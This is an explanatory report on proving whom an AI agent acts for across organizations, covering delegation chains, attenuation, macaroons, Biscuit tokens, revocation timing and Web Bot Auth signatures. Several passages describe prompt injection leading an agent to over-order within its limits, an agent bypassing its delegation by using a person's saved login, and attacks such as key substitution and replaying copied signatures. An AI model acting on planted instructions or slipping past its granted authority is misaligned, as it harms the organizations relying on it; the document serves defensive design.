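# Proving whom an AI agent acts for when it deals with another organization

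## What a receiving organization needs to know about an agent's principal

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching a catalogue, filling in a form or placing an order. When an agent from one organization contacts a service run by another, the service has to establish whom the agent acts for before it ships goods or releases data. A password and a login session are usually enough to identify a human customer, but they fit agents poorly because the program making the request, the company running it and the person who wanted the job done may belong to three different organizations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined a project on applying existing identity standards to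 agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Suppose Dana, who works in purchasing at a company called Acme, asks an AI assistant to renew a software license with the supplier, Borea. An outside AI company runs the assistant. The assistant works out how many seats Acme still uses, then hands the ordering to a purchasing agent run by a third firm, and that agent contacts Borea. Borea has sold to Acme before but has never dealt with the third firm.

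Borea is the relying party, the service that receives an agent's request and must decide whether to honor it. An operator is a company that runs an agent's software, and the example has two, the AI company and the third firm. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for the act. Borea will send its invoice to Acme, so the principal is Acme rather than either operator. Dana is the employee whose instruction commits Acme. Technical documents often call the human the principal, which here would be Dana. Borea has reason to care about both, since an order from somebody at Acme who has no authority to spend Acme's money is worth little.

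Before it renews anything, Borea's ordering service has several separate questions to answer:

1. Which software is calling? Here it is the third firm's purchasing agent, and Borea may also want to know which running copy of it.
2. Who operates that software? The third firm.
3. What authority does the agent hold? Perhaps to renew one license for up to 40 seats, and to buy nothing else.
4. Through whom did the authority pass? From Dana to the assistant, and from the assistant to the purchasing agent.
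5. For which principal does the agent act? Acme, through Dana.
6. Can Borea check all of this without calling Acme?

Most of this list comes from *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026). This report adds the operator because the operator is the party that can repair or switch off a misbehaving agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, lists the operator's signature as the first check and what the person allowed as the second.

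The sixth question reflects Reece's objection to requiring a call to Acme for every request. It may look odd, since a call seems the natural safeguard, but each call adds delay, and Borea's service would stop working whenever Acme's systems were down. Acme would also learn when and where its agent used its authority each time. Borea would also need to have a genuine number for Acme already, because it couldn't trust one supplied in the request. On the other hand, a supplier that never calls may act on authority that Acme withdrew an hour ago, unless it has learned of the withdrawal some other way.

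Not every request needs all six answers. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) separates the reasons for asking: assigning liability when something goes wrong, keeping out malicious traffic, serving agents more efficiently, and protecting businesses that depend on customers seeing advertisements and upgrades. These reasons require different information, and some may not require identity at all. Flanagan worries about what the answers reveal in combination. A record of visits to several airline websites reveals much less about a traveler than the instruction behind them, which might mention a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview that the traveler's employer should not hear about. Instructions can also reveal company secrets. If Dana's instruction includes a spending limit and the agent passes the instruction on as proof of authority,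 Borea learns Acme's highest price before making an offer.

Reece's document, like several other proposals for agents, is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can post one with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft has no formal standing as a standard, lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it, and carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". To gain formal standing, a specification must pass public review and be approved by the IETF's steering group, as *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) was. Reece's draft is an individual submission that expires in March 2027. Reece has also filed a patent disclosure with the IETF (2026) that concerns the requirements section of an earlier version, and maintains software that implements those requirements. That is a reason for some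 caution about Reece's claim that no widely deployed mechanism does the whole job. The draft's distinctions don't depend on that claim, and a reader can test them against Dana's case.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

Most ways of answering Borea's questions rest on pairs of keys, which are essentially very large numbers. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Software combines a message with the private key to produce a digital signature, a short piece of data sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can then run a calculation that succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has changed the message since. Computing the private key from the public one would take impossibly long. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain private key signed exactly this message, but not who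 the holder is or whether the message is true.

A claim is a statement about an identity or authority that others can check using a signature, for example that a certain agent may renew Acme's license. A token is a packet of claims, usually signed by the server that issued it, which a program attaches to its requests.

To check a signature, Borea needs the right public key. It can look for the key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, which translates names such as acme.example into machine addresses. Whoever controls a name can also publish other records under it, including public keys.

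None of this causes much trouble inside Acme, because its mail, files and accounting software all accept the same login server as the authority on identities. They form a trust domain, a set of systems under one administration that accept the same identity authority. The login server's public key is their trust anchor, a public key or issuer that a relying party accepts as the starting point for checking signatures. A signature made with one key can certify the next key, and so on down a chain, but the checker must accept the first key for some reason other than a signature. Borea has a different administration and a different trust anchor, so it doesn't accept Acme's login server as an authority.

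OAuth, the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, works well for agents within a single trust domain. It may fall short across several domains, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards.

Tokens also differ in what a thief can do with them. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, as a cinema ticket does, so presenting one doesn't prove the identity of the person or program using it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo observe in NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that bearer tokens, like the fixed API keys that many programs use as passwords, are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

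The remedy is proof of possession, which is evidence that whoever presents a credential controls the key the issuer tied it to. The issuer writes the agent's public key, or a fingerprint of that key, into the token. The agent then signs its request with the matching private key. Borea checks the issuer's signature on the token and the agent's signature on the request, and refuses the request if either check fails. Somebody who copies the token out of a log cannot produce the agent's signature. A private key can also leak, but it never has to leave the machine that uses it, whereas the agent has to send the token to use it.

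### Identity, authority and trust

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Borea could be certain that the caller is the third firm's purchasing agent without knowing whether Acme wants a license. Flanagan points out that a service can also confirm an agent's authority for an action without knowing which person granted it. For example, a token from Acme for one renewal would be enough, even if it didn't name Dana.

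Even with good answers on both points, Borea must still decide whether to let the agent proceed. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity systems now being built to knowing who is at the door, which does not tell the householder whether to open it. The purchasing agent may hold genuine authority and misuse it, for instance because it read a web page in which somebody had planted instructions (prompt injection). Reece considers such misuse outside the scope of any delegation scheme, which can limit what an agent may do but cannot make it act well within those limits. Loosemore therefore wants the receiving service to add its own safeguards, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before an unusual or irreversible step, and a way to undo the result. These work even when an agent has no credentials of its own.

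Many agents do arrive that way, because their users have lent them a password or a logged-in browser. The specification by Jones and colleagues distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, one party gives another some of its authority and both stay visible as separate parties, so Borea sees an agent acting for Dana. In impersonation, the agent receives a limited credential from a token server that identifies only Dana, so Borea cannot tell the two apart. NIST also uses the word "impersonation" for a cruder arrangement, common with today's agents, in which the agent uses its principal's own credentials. Neither form need involve fraud, since Dana may have agreed to it. Spoofing means falsely presenting oneself as another sender, operator or principal.

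Jones and colleagues do not treat impersonation as improper. The server that issues the limited credential can restrict it to certain rights, a short period or a single use. A lent password has no such limits, but it is practical because it works with Borea's ordinary login page. Either way, impersonation leaves Borea unable to answer its first, second and fourth questions. If Acme later disputes the order, Borea's log will show that Dana placed it, and Borea won't be able to tell from the log whether the clicks were Dana's or the agent's. South argues for replacing impersonation with delegation for this reason. NIST's two writers agree, though they expect people to keep sharing credentials with consumer agents unless the secure way is also the easy one.

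A formal delegation does not solve the problem if the agent also keeps Dana's password. Borea may receive and verify a valid token while the agent uses the password to reach the same account by another route. Reece therefore treats a successful check as establishing only that the delegation the agent presented was valid. Whether that delegation governed the agent's actions depends on whether the agent had another way into the account, which Borea usually cannot see.

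### Finding a key and knowing whose it is

Suppose everyone on Dana's side delegates properly. Acme's server signs a delegation to the assistant, the assistant signs a narrower one to the purchasing agent, and nobody shares a password. Borea still has to obtain Acme's public key and confirm that it belongs to Acme. Reece separates these tasks because only one has a technical solution.

Acquisition means obtaining a candidate key for an organization that the relying party does not know. A mechanism can do all of this. Each organization publishes its keys through a generally available system, such as the DNS, that it joins on its own, and the two sides need no prior agreement.

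Binding means establishing that the key represents the real organization whose name it carries. An impostor could register the name acme-purchasing.example, publish a key there and sign a delegation with it. Borea's software would fetch the key and find the signatures valid, but they would show only that whoever controls acme-purchasing.example approved the order. To connect the key with the company that pays Borea's invoices, somebody first has to take a step outside the exchange of messages, such as writing the key into a contract or calling a number that Borea already had. Borea can leave this to a third party that checks companies and vouches for their keys, but it then depends on how well the third party checks them.

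Borea can demand less assurance for a copy of its price list than for a three-year contract. It also needs to confirm only once that a key belongs to a given customer. When Acme changes its key, it can sign the new key with the old one, and Borea can accept the new key without repeating the check, provided nobody stole the old key first. A renewal is easier than a first sale because Borea could have recorded Acme's key at the original sale. If Acme were a new customer, Borea would still have to make the initial check, whatever cryptography it used.

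### Email as a precedent

Email has had a version of Borea's problem for decades. A mail server accepts messages from servers it has had no contact with before, and the sender fills in the line that identifies the sender. Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the standard for passing mail between servers, concedes that even fairly casual users can connect directly to a receiving server and forge a message that fools a naive recipient. Fooling an expert takes more skill, but not enough to deter someone determined.

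Klensin nevertheless calls most attempts to stop people from entering other people's addresses as the sender misguided, partly because they would also block people who legitimately send mail on behalf of others. An assistant that writes to Borea from Dana's address looks, to a mail server, much like a forger doing the same. Intermediaries, the parties that pass a message on between its origin and the relying party, make verification harder still, because checks between mail servers generally authenticate one server to the next and leave the earlier part of the route unverified. Borea is in the same position when it can identify the third firm but not the assistant or Dana.

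Domain owners have since gained ways to authenticate mail that uses their names, most recently through the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, and researchers have measured how many owners use them and how often forgers get through. No comparable record exists yet for agents. Email is a better parallel for identity than for authority, because a mail server decides only whether to deliver a message, while Borea decides whether to bind Acme to a contract. But both have to decide how to treat strangers. Klensin grants that a server may refuse mail for any sensible operational or technical reason, but warns that if sites refuse mail too freely, email will lose the universal reach that makes it valuable. Borea could likewise refuse every agent whose operator it does not know, but this would block Acme's renewal as well as forgeries.

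## What a chain of delegations can prove in theory

Suppose Borea has confirmed Acme's public key and receives an order from a purchasing agent it has never dealt with. It still has to trace the order back to that key through two delegations that nobody at Borea witnessed. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), working at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, developed a logic for this kind of inference in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*. They wanted designers to state their assumptions about trust precisely, so that anyone who disliked a conclusion could find the assumption responsible for it.

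### From Acme's key to the agent's order

The logic uses two relations. "A says s" means that the checker may proceed as though A had made the statement s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says something, the checker may take B to say it too. A and B can be people, companies, programs or keys. Borea's computers receive Dana's statements only as data over some channel, and a valid signature serves as a channel from whoever holds the private key.

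A handoff rule extends these relations. If A, or somebody who already speaks for A, says that B ⇒ A, the checker may conclude that B ⇒ A. The rule adds little to B's power, since without it B could still ask A to repeat each statement.

Borea has to bring two assumptions of its own: that Acme's key speaks for Acme, and that Acme speaks for the name "Dana at Acme", meaning that Borea will believe Acme about which key is Dana's. It can then reason as follows:

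1. Acme's key says that Dana's key ⇒ Dana. Acme's key speaks for Acme and Acme speaks for Dana, so Dana's key ⇒ Dana.
2. Dana's key says that the assistant's key ⇒ Dana. By the handoff rule, the assistant's key ⇒ Dana.
3. The assistant's key says that the purchasing agent's key ⇒ Dana. The assistant's key already speaks for Dana, so the purchasing agent's key ⇒ Dana.
4. The purchasing agent's key says "renew the license". Therefore Dana says "renew the license".

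The assumption that Acme speaks for Dana gives Acme no new power. Borea already trusts Acme to certify keys, so Acme could make up a key, certify it as Dana's and place an order with it. Borea can accept this because Acme is responsible for the order either way. But the chain would be poor evidence in a dispute between Acme and Dana over who placed the order.

A more serious problem is that step 3 lets the purchasing agent speak for Dana about everything, and step 4 mentions nobody but Dana. The effect is that of impersonation. Lampson and colleagues therefore added a compound party, "B for A", which stands for B acting on A's behalf. They built it from quotation. The purchasing agent can quote Dana as ordering a thousand seats, and the quotation by itself proves only that the agent made it. It gains force when A has said that B, while quoting A, speaks for "B for A", and B has accepted by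 making the same statement. Both have to consent because both contribute to what follows. For Acme, this takes three steps:

1. Dana says that the assistant, when it quotes Dana, speaks for "the assistant for Dana". The assistant accepts.
2. The assistant, quoting Dana, makes the corresponding statement about the purchasing agent. Step 1 turns this into a statement by "the assistant for Dana". The purchasing agent accepts.
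3. The purchasing agent signs the order, quoting "the assistant for Dana". Borea concludes that "the purchasing agent for (the assistant for Dana)" says "renew the license".

At this point Borea may treat the request as made for Dana. It does not have to grant the request, because the logic does not make an agent for Dana as powerful as Dana. Borea has to specify in its own access rule whether such an agent may renew.

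The derivation also uses the names of two agents. To connect a key to either name, Borea must trust somebody to certify the keys of the AI company and the third firm. The delegations could instead identify the agents only by their keys. Borea could then check the whole chain starting from Acme's key alone, but it would learn only that certain keys had acted, not who operates the software behind them.

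*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an operating system that checked credentials by these rules on the computers of the time, efficiently enough to support a substantial user community.

### Attenuation

"Speaks for" is all or nothing in its basic form, though Lampson and colleagues mention qualified versions, such as speaking for someone only on requests to read a file. Attenuation applies such a qualification at every hop. Let S₀ be the set of actions that Acme permits Dana, S₁ the set that Dana passes to the assistant, and S₂ the set that the assistant passes to the purchasing agent. Attenuation requires that S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀, so each set may omit actions from the one before it but may not add any. For example, Dana might have authority to buy any software, the assistant to renew Borea's license for up to 60 seats, and the purchasing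 agent to renew it for up to 40 seats before Friday.

A checker can enforce this by comparing each grant with the previous one and rejecting the chain if any grant is wider. To do so, it needs enough information to compare them. For example, whether "up to 40 seats" is wider than "under $5,000" depends on the price per seat. Alternatively, the checker can require the request to satisfy every restriction in the chain. If the purchasing agent then writes itself a limit of 500 seats, the 40-seat limit still applies.

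Reece objects that where multi-hop delegation exists at all, often only the issuer's own policy prevents a party from passing on more authority than it received, so an outsider cannot verify that this hasn't happened. OAuth token exchange can record that one party acts for another, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to verify this limit over a long chain.

The subset rule also covers only one request at a time. An agent that may renew up to 40 seats could place the order twice unless the grant allows only one use and someone tracks whether it has been used. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks past actions and budgets for this reason. The system's guarantee assumes that it admits actions one at a time, which would be hard to arrange across several suppliers that don't share records.

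Somebody also has to choose the limits, and some of the systems in the survey use a language model to match permissions to the task. Cryptography can stop a later agent from widening a grant, but it cannot show whether the original grant was sensible.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds attenuation into the token itself. It uses HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody can produce it without the key or work out the key from the string.

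Suppose that at the original sale Borea gave Acme a macaroon for managing its license. Borea chose a random identifier and a secret root key K, and the chain grew like this:

- h₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Borea computes this and gives Acme the identifier and h₀.
- h₁ = HMAC(h₀, "renewals only"). Dana's software adds this restriction and gives the assistant the identifier, the restriction and h₁.
- h₂ = HMAC(h₁, "at most 40 seats"). The assistant adds the seat limit and gives the purchasing agent the identifier, both restrictions and h₂.

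Each result is the key for the next step. The purchasing agent can add "before Friday" by computing HMAC(h₂, "before Friday"), without asking anyone. To remove the seat limit, it would need h₁, which it cannot recover from h₂. If it deleted "at most 40 seats" and sent h₂ anyway, Borea would recompute the chain from K, get h₁ instead of h₂, and refuse. When the strings match, Borea tests each restriction (a "caveat", in the paper's terms) against the request.

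The protection works only against parties further down the chain. The assistant still has h₁, and a dishonest or hijacked assistant could hand it over.

This design suits a renewal well. Borea is checking a credential it issued, so it needs neither Acme's public key nor a call to Acme. A new supplier would have no such credential to check. Acme could mint its own macaroons, but the supplier would need K to verify them, and anyone with K can produce a macaroon with any restrictions or none. Each supplier could then forge Acme's orders to every other supplier that relied on the same key. Birgisson and colleagues concede that this is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key credentials.

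They accepted it for speed. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, a signature with RSA (a common public-key method) took 458, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000. The difference was a strong argument for a cloud service handling many small requests, but it matters less to a supplier deciding whether to accept a contract.

### Public-key variants

Biscuit, a token format that is now an Eclipse Foundation project, keeps the chain but replaces the hashes with signatures. Acme would sign a first block containing the authority it grants and a new public key. The matching private key travels with the token, according to project notes reposted on RustRepo. To add a restriction, the holder writes a new block, generates another key pair, and uses the private key it received to sign the block and the new public key. It then passes on the token with only the new private key.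 A recipient cannot remove the last block because it never received the private key that goes with the block before it. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks.

Borea could check all of this with Acme's root public key, which wouldn't let it forge tokens. Biscuit's documentation presents this as the main difference from macaroons. The two also differ in how they express restrictions. A macaroon's caveat is a string of bytes, so each service has to invent its own way of writing and testing conditions. Biscuit instead uses a general logic language, as Clever Cloud explained in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). A shared language matters more between companies than within one, because Borea can't enforce a restriction it can't interpret.

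Biscuit is still a bearer token, according to the documentation of its Haskell version. So is a macaroon, although a caveat can add proof of possession by requiring a fresh signature from a particular private key. The basic chains also don't identify the parties in the middle. Biscuit's specification calls for throwaway keys that the holder destroys after use. Borea would learn that somebody had narrowed Acme's grant twice, but not that the assistant or the purchasing agent had done it. The "B for A" logic identifies them, but requires stable keys for everyone involved.

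### The confused deputy

An agent with valid authority can still apply it to the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

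Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to write the statistics with its own permission and the debugging output with the user's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. To make the compiler write debugging output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user didn't have.

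The third firm's purchasing agent is in a similar position if it also works for Corvo, another of Borea's customers. If a request from Acme's side contains Corvo's license number, and Borea checks only whether the agent may renew licenses, Borea will renew Corvo's license. Borea therefore has to check both whether the agent may renew licenses and whether Dana, for whom it acts, is entitled to deal with this license. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise want systems to check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it.

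Giving the agent all of Dana's permissions would be simpler, but anyone who took over the agent could then do everything Dana can. Reece calls such an agent an over-privileged deputy.

Hardy's story shows a gap in Borea's double check. The purchasing agent holds one delegation from Acme and another from Corvo. If it attaches Corvo's delegation to an order that came from Acme's side, both tests still pass. The agent's software has to keep its clients' authority separate, and Borea cannot verify that it does.

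### Reece's ten requirements

Reece's draft turns these problems into ten requirements for delegation between organizations. It states R8 and R9 as recommendations and the rest as obligations.

| Concern | Requirement | In Acme's case |
|---|---|---|
| The chain | R1: narrowing | Borea can verify from the credential alone that no hop widened the authority |
| | R4: proof of possession | A thief who copies the credential cannot use it |
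| | R5: constant principal | Neither agent can put another name in place of Dana's unnoticed |
| | R6: two tests | The agent's authority and Dana's entitlement must both cover the renewal |
| Dealings between strangers | R2: no prior agreement | Borea can obtain Acme's key and check the chain without a special arrangement |
| | R3: no callback | Borea can decide without contacting Acme during the request |
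| | R7: revocation | Borea can verify withdrawals offline, and refuses when its information is too old |
| People and records | R8: audit | Acme, both operators and Borea can combine their logs, and nobody can alter one undetected |
| | R10: human approval | Acme can require a person to approve certain actions as they happen |
| Existing systems | R9: no new format | The scheme works over identity and messaging systems already in use |

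No construction described so far provides every property in the table. Biscuit, for instance, provides narrowing and local checking but not proof of possession. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two layers of evidence with an earlier list of nine requirements. One layer is a delegation chain signed hop by hop, and the other is a record that traces authority to a named human.

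R10 is the newest and most demanding requirement. Suppose Acme wants a person to approve any order above $10,000. The delegation must include that condition, and no agent along the chain may drop it. The approval must match one exact order, including the quantity, the license and the principal, and Borea may rely on it only once. If Borea doesn't understand the condition, it must refuse the order.

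Refusing an order must also leave the approval usable. Otherwise an attacker could keep using up Dana's approvals by sending Borea orders that nearly matched, while Borea's log showed it correctly refusing bad requests. The developers of EMILIA and OASNT told Reece that their systems meet much of R10, but neither system yet carries the approval condition inside the delegation. Reece suspects that current token formats cannot express it. Even a perfect implementation would prove only which text the system had committed to showing the approver, not that the approver read or understood it.

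### Checking offline and revoking quickly

R3 and R7 are in tension. If Borea never calls Acme during a request, it will not know to reject a credential that Acme has withdrawn until the credential expires or Borea obtains a newer revocation list (a signed list of withdrawn credentials).

Suppose the credential has a lifetime of L hours and is e hours old when Acme revokes it. Borea accepts a revocation list until it is M hours old, and its current copy has age a at the moment of revocation. Assume that Borea fetches a new list only when its copy is M hours old, and that every later list includes the revocation. The credential then stays usable for L − e or M − a hours after it is revoked, whichever is shorter.

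Say that Acme revokes the purchasing agent's credential at 11:00, and that Borea's list dates from 10:30.

| Credential valid | Oldest list Borea accepts | Still usable for | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 17:00 | No list | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 09:00 to 17:00 | 4 hours | 3 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| 09:00 to 17:00 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10:45 to 11:15 | No list | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

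In the second row, for example, the credential has six hours left, but the list becomes too old at 14:30, three and a half hours after the revocation. The worst case is when Acme revokes the credential just after both issuing it and publishing a list.

Each improvement has a drawback. With a one-hour limit, Borea must turn away all of Acme's agents, including the legitimate ones, if it can't get a new list for an hour. Accepting the old list would let the legitimate agents keep working, but anyone who could block the download could then keep a revoked credential usable until it expired. Half-hour credentials make lists unnecessary, but the agent needs 16 of them to cover an eight-hour day, and Acme's server has to be available to issue each one. The agent now depends on Acme instead of Borea doing so, which is still some gain because Acme can renew a credential without learning where the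 agent uses it.

Lampson and colleagues suggested a lifetime of about 30 minutes for delegations. They also noted that a conclusion lasts only as long as the shortest-lived statement behind it. The short lifetime has to be on the link that somebody may want to withdraw, because a short-lived link elsewhere in the chain can be renewed by someone else. If Dana's delegation to the assistant lasts a month, and the assistant issues the purchasing agent a new half-hour credential whenever the old one runs out, Dana's change of mind may have no effect for weeks.

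Another of their proposals splits the job between a well-protected authority, normally offline, that signs a long-lived statement and an online server that countersigns it for short periods. Borea requires both signatures. An attacker who takes over the online server can delay a revocation but cannot create new authority. Macaroons allow something similar through third-party caveats, which require the holder to collect a fresh proof from another service before making a request. Acme could add such a caveat and stop issuing proofs to an agent it no longer trusted. Borea would still never have to call Acme, because the agent would collect the proof.

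### What a valid chain leaves open

A chain can be valid even when prompt injection has misled the agent. Dana asked for a renewal that matched Acme's use. If a planted instruction on a web page leads the purchasing agent to order 40 seats when Acme needs 12, the order is within the limit and all the signatures are valid. Attenuation caps the loss at 28 unnecessary seats, but it cannot detect the error. Zhou and Zhang describe the difficulty as one of information that may influence a decision but has no authority to approve it. An agent has to read web pages to do its work, and the delegation chain doesn't record which page influenced its decision.

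Permission for one step doesn't carry over to the next either. An agent allowed to read Acme's usage records isn't automatically allowed to send them to Borea to support the order. Borea can check its own part of the job, but it can't see what the agent did with Acme's data along the way.

A valid chain also doesn't give Borea a reason to trust the firms in the middle. Email has a similar chain of signatures from intermediaries, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). A receiver can verify every ARC signature and still have to decide whether to believe the signers.

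An agent can still bypass the whole chain by using Dana's saved login. If checking software can't rule out a bypass like this, Reece wants it to return "indeterminate" on whether the delegation governed the action. The problem is worst for R10, because an agent with Dana's credentials can also supply Dana's approval.

Acme can do more about this than Borea can. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary keeps the passwords and the agent never sees them. In one, SUDP, the user approves a description of a single operation, and a separate custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation itself. Borea could try refusing password logins from agents, but it would first have to distinguish an agent's session from Dana's.

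## Signing web requests to prove who operates the agent

Websites can most easily distinguish an agent's session from Dana's when the operator wants its agent to be recognized. Search engines have long wanted the same for their crawlers, the programs that read websites to build an index. Websites recognize crawlers mainly by three signals, which agents also use.

### Names, addresses and reverse lookups

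Agents usually reach websites over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. An HTTP request includes headers, which are labeled lines of text, and one of them, the user-agent string, names the software making the request. The string for Google's agent contains the words "compatible; Google-Agent", as PPC Land reported, but anyone can send the same words. In slides for an IETF meeting, Google estimated that changing the string in an ordinary Chrome browser takes less than a minute. Even honest operators may not put their own name there, because many agents work through a standard browser and keep its name so that pages display properly.

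The address a request comes from is harder to fake, because the reply goes back to it. Some operators therefore publish the ranges of addresses they use. According to Google's slides, this works only if the operator shares the range with nobody else, which is difficult for a newcomer to arrange. Many operators rent machines from a cloud company, whose other customers use the same addresses. In *A Scanner Named ARWP*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) traced 56 requests from an unfamiliar scanner to eight addresses, all in ranges that GitHub, a code-hosting company, publishes for the machines that run its customers' jobs. The addresses identified the platform but not which customer ran the scanner.

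A reverse DNS lookup finds the domain name recorded for an IP address. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, used one on a visitor that claimed to be the crawler of Yandex, a Russian search engine, and got back a name under yandex.com. But whoever controls a block of addresses writes its reverse records and could enter Yandex's name there. A full check therefore also looks up the returned name to confirm that it leads back to the same address, a step Willison did not take.

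Willison's experiment also shows that correctly identifying a visitor may not reveal who sent it. Willison had asked ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing assistant, to open a new test page. Just over a minute later, the crawler for Microsoft's search engine Bing arrived, and Microsoft's own checking tool confirmed its IP address. Yandex's crawler visited a second test page. Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites, had alerted the search engines through a feature that Willison had apparently switched on and forgotten. Willison instead concluded that ChatGPT was leaking the pages' URLs, and published the claim.

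### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces these signals with a digital signature on each request. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, building on HTTP Message Signatures, a finished IETF standard for signing selected parts of a request. The current text is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by employees of Cloudflare and Google. An IETF working group adopted it on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's document history. It therefore has more backing than an individual submission such as Reece's, but it is still a draft.

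The operator starts by generating a key pair. Its software hashes the public key to get a key identifier, so the operator can't choose the identifier. Meunier and Major forbid shared secret keys like those macaroons rely on.

The operator then publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed path on its own domain. Relying parties fetch the file over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, which confirms that it came from that domain. Each request the agent sends carries three additional headers:

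- Signature-Agent gives the web address that leads to the operator's keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with details such as its expiry time.
- Signature contains the signature itself.

The signature covers only chosen parts of the request. The agent's software copies those parts into a string, one per line, adds the details from Signature-Input as the last line, and signs the result. The string must include the destination, which can be just the domain (labeled "@authority") or the full address of the page. It must also include the Signature-Agent entry, the creation and expiry times, the key identifier and the tag "web-bot-auth". The tag lets a relying party ignore signatures made for other purposes.

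The request that Willison recorded in August 2025 shows what this looks like in practice. ChatGPT agent had signed the following:

| Signed item | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Willison's site | The signature fails at any other site |
| Method | GET | It can fetch a page but not submit a form by the usual POST method |
| Path | The test page | It fails for other pages on the site |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | It identifies where to find the key |
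| Created | August 4, 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | |
| Expires | August 4, 2025, 21:53:58 UTC | It is valid for 3,600 seconds |
| Nonce | A random string | A site can use it to detect repeats |

The signed details also included the key identifier, the tag and the signature algorithm, Ed25519. OpenAI signed more than the current draft requires, since the request method, path and nonce are all optional. The user-agent string was that of ordinary Chrome on a Mac, and Willison briefly suspected ChatGPT of hiding its identity before noticing the signature.

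### Checking a signature

If the third firm's purchasing agent signs its requests in this way, Borea's server makes these checks:

1. It reads the three headers, and may reject the request if they are malformed.
2. It selects the signature with the right tag.
3. It looks for the key identifier among the keys it has already fetched from the address in Signature-Agent. If the key isn't there, it can fetch the directory.
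4. It confirms that the signature covers the required parts and hasn't expired.
5. It rebuilds the signed string from the request that actually arrived, in the order that Signature-Input gives.
6. It tests the signature against that string with the public key.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that wrote its own checking software, warned against assuming a fixed order and against adding a second pair of quotation marks around the Signature-Agent value. Either mistake produces a different string, so a genuine signature fails the check. SeatGeek found its mismatches by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's software and comparing the strings. The key SeatGeek fetched from OpenAI's directory has the same identifier as the key in Willison's log.

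If Borea stores keys by identifier alone in step 3, an attacker can pass off its own requests as OpenAI's. The attacker publishes a key on its own domain and sends Borea a request that correctly names that domain, so Borea fetches and stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but puts chatgpt.com in Signature-Agent. Borea's server finds the stored key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because Borea never contacts OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require Borea to store each key with the address it came from.

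Fetching a directory also carries some risk, because a stranger's request determines which address Borea's server contacts. An attacker could direct the server to a machine inside Borea's network or to an enormous file. Borea should therefore block internal addresses and limit the size and duration of each download.

If the directory is down and Borea has no stored copy of the key, Borea can't tell whether the signature is valid. The draft calls such a request "unverified" and advises sites to weigh that alongside their other evidence about the visitor. Most requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature shows nothing about the sender, not even whether it is a person or a program.

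### Reusing a copied signature

A copied signature works until it expires. HTTPS hides the headers in transit, but every machine that decrypts the request can read them and may log them. Willison's request passed through Cloudflare and the hosting company Heroku. Heroku's timestamp is about two seconds after the signing time, so the signature stayed usable for nearly an hour after the request arrived.

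What somebody could do with a copy depends on which parts the operator signed. Suppose the purchasing agent looks up a license on Borea's site, and an attacker obtains the request from a log:

| Signed parts | What the attacker can send to Borea before the signature expires |
|---|---|
| Domain only | Anything, including an order for 1,000 seats |
| Domain, method and path | The same kind of request to the same page, with different details |
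| Domain, method and full address | The same, except that any details in the address are fixed |
| All of these and a digest of the body | Only a repeat of the original request |

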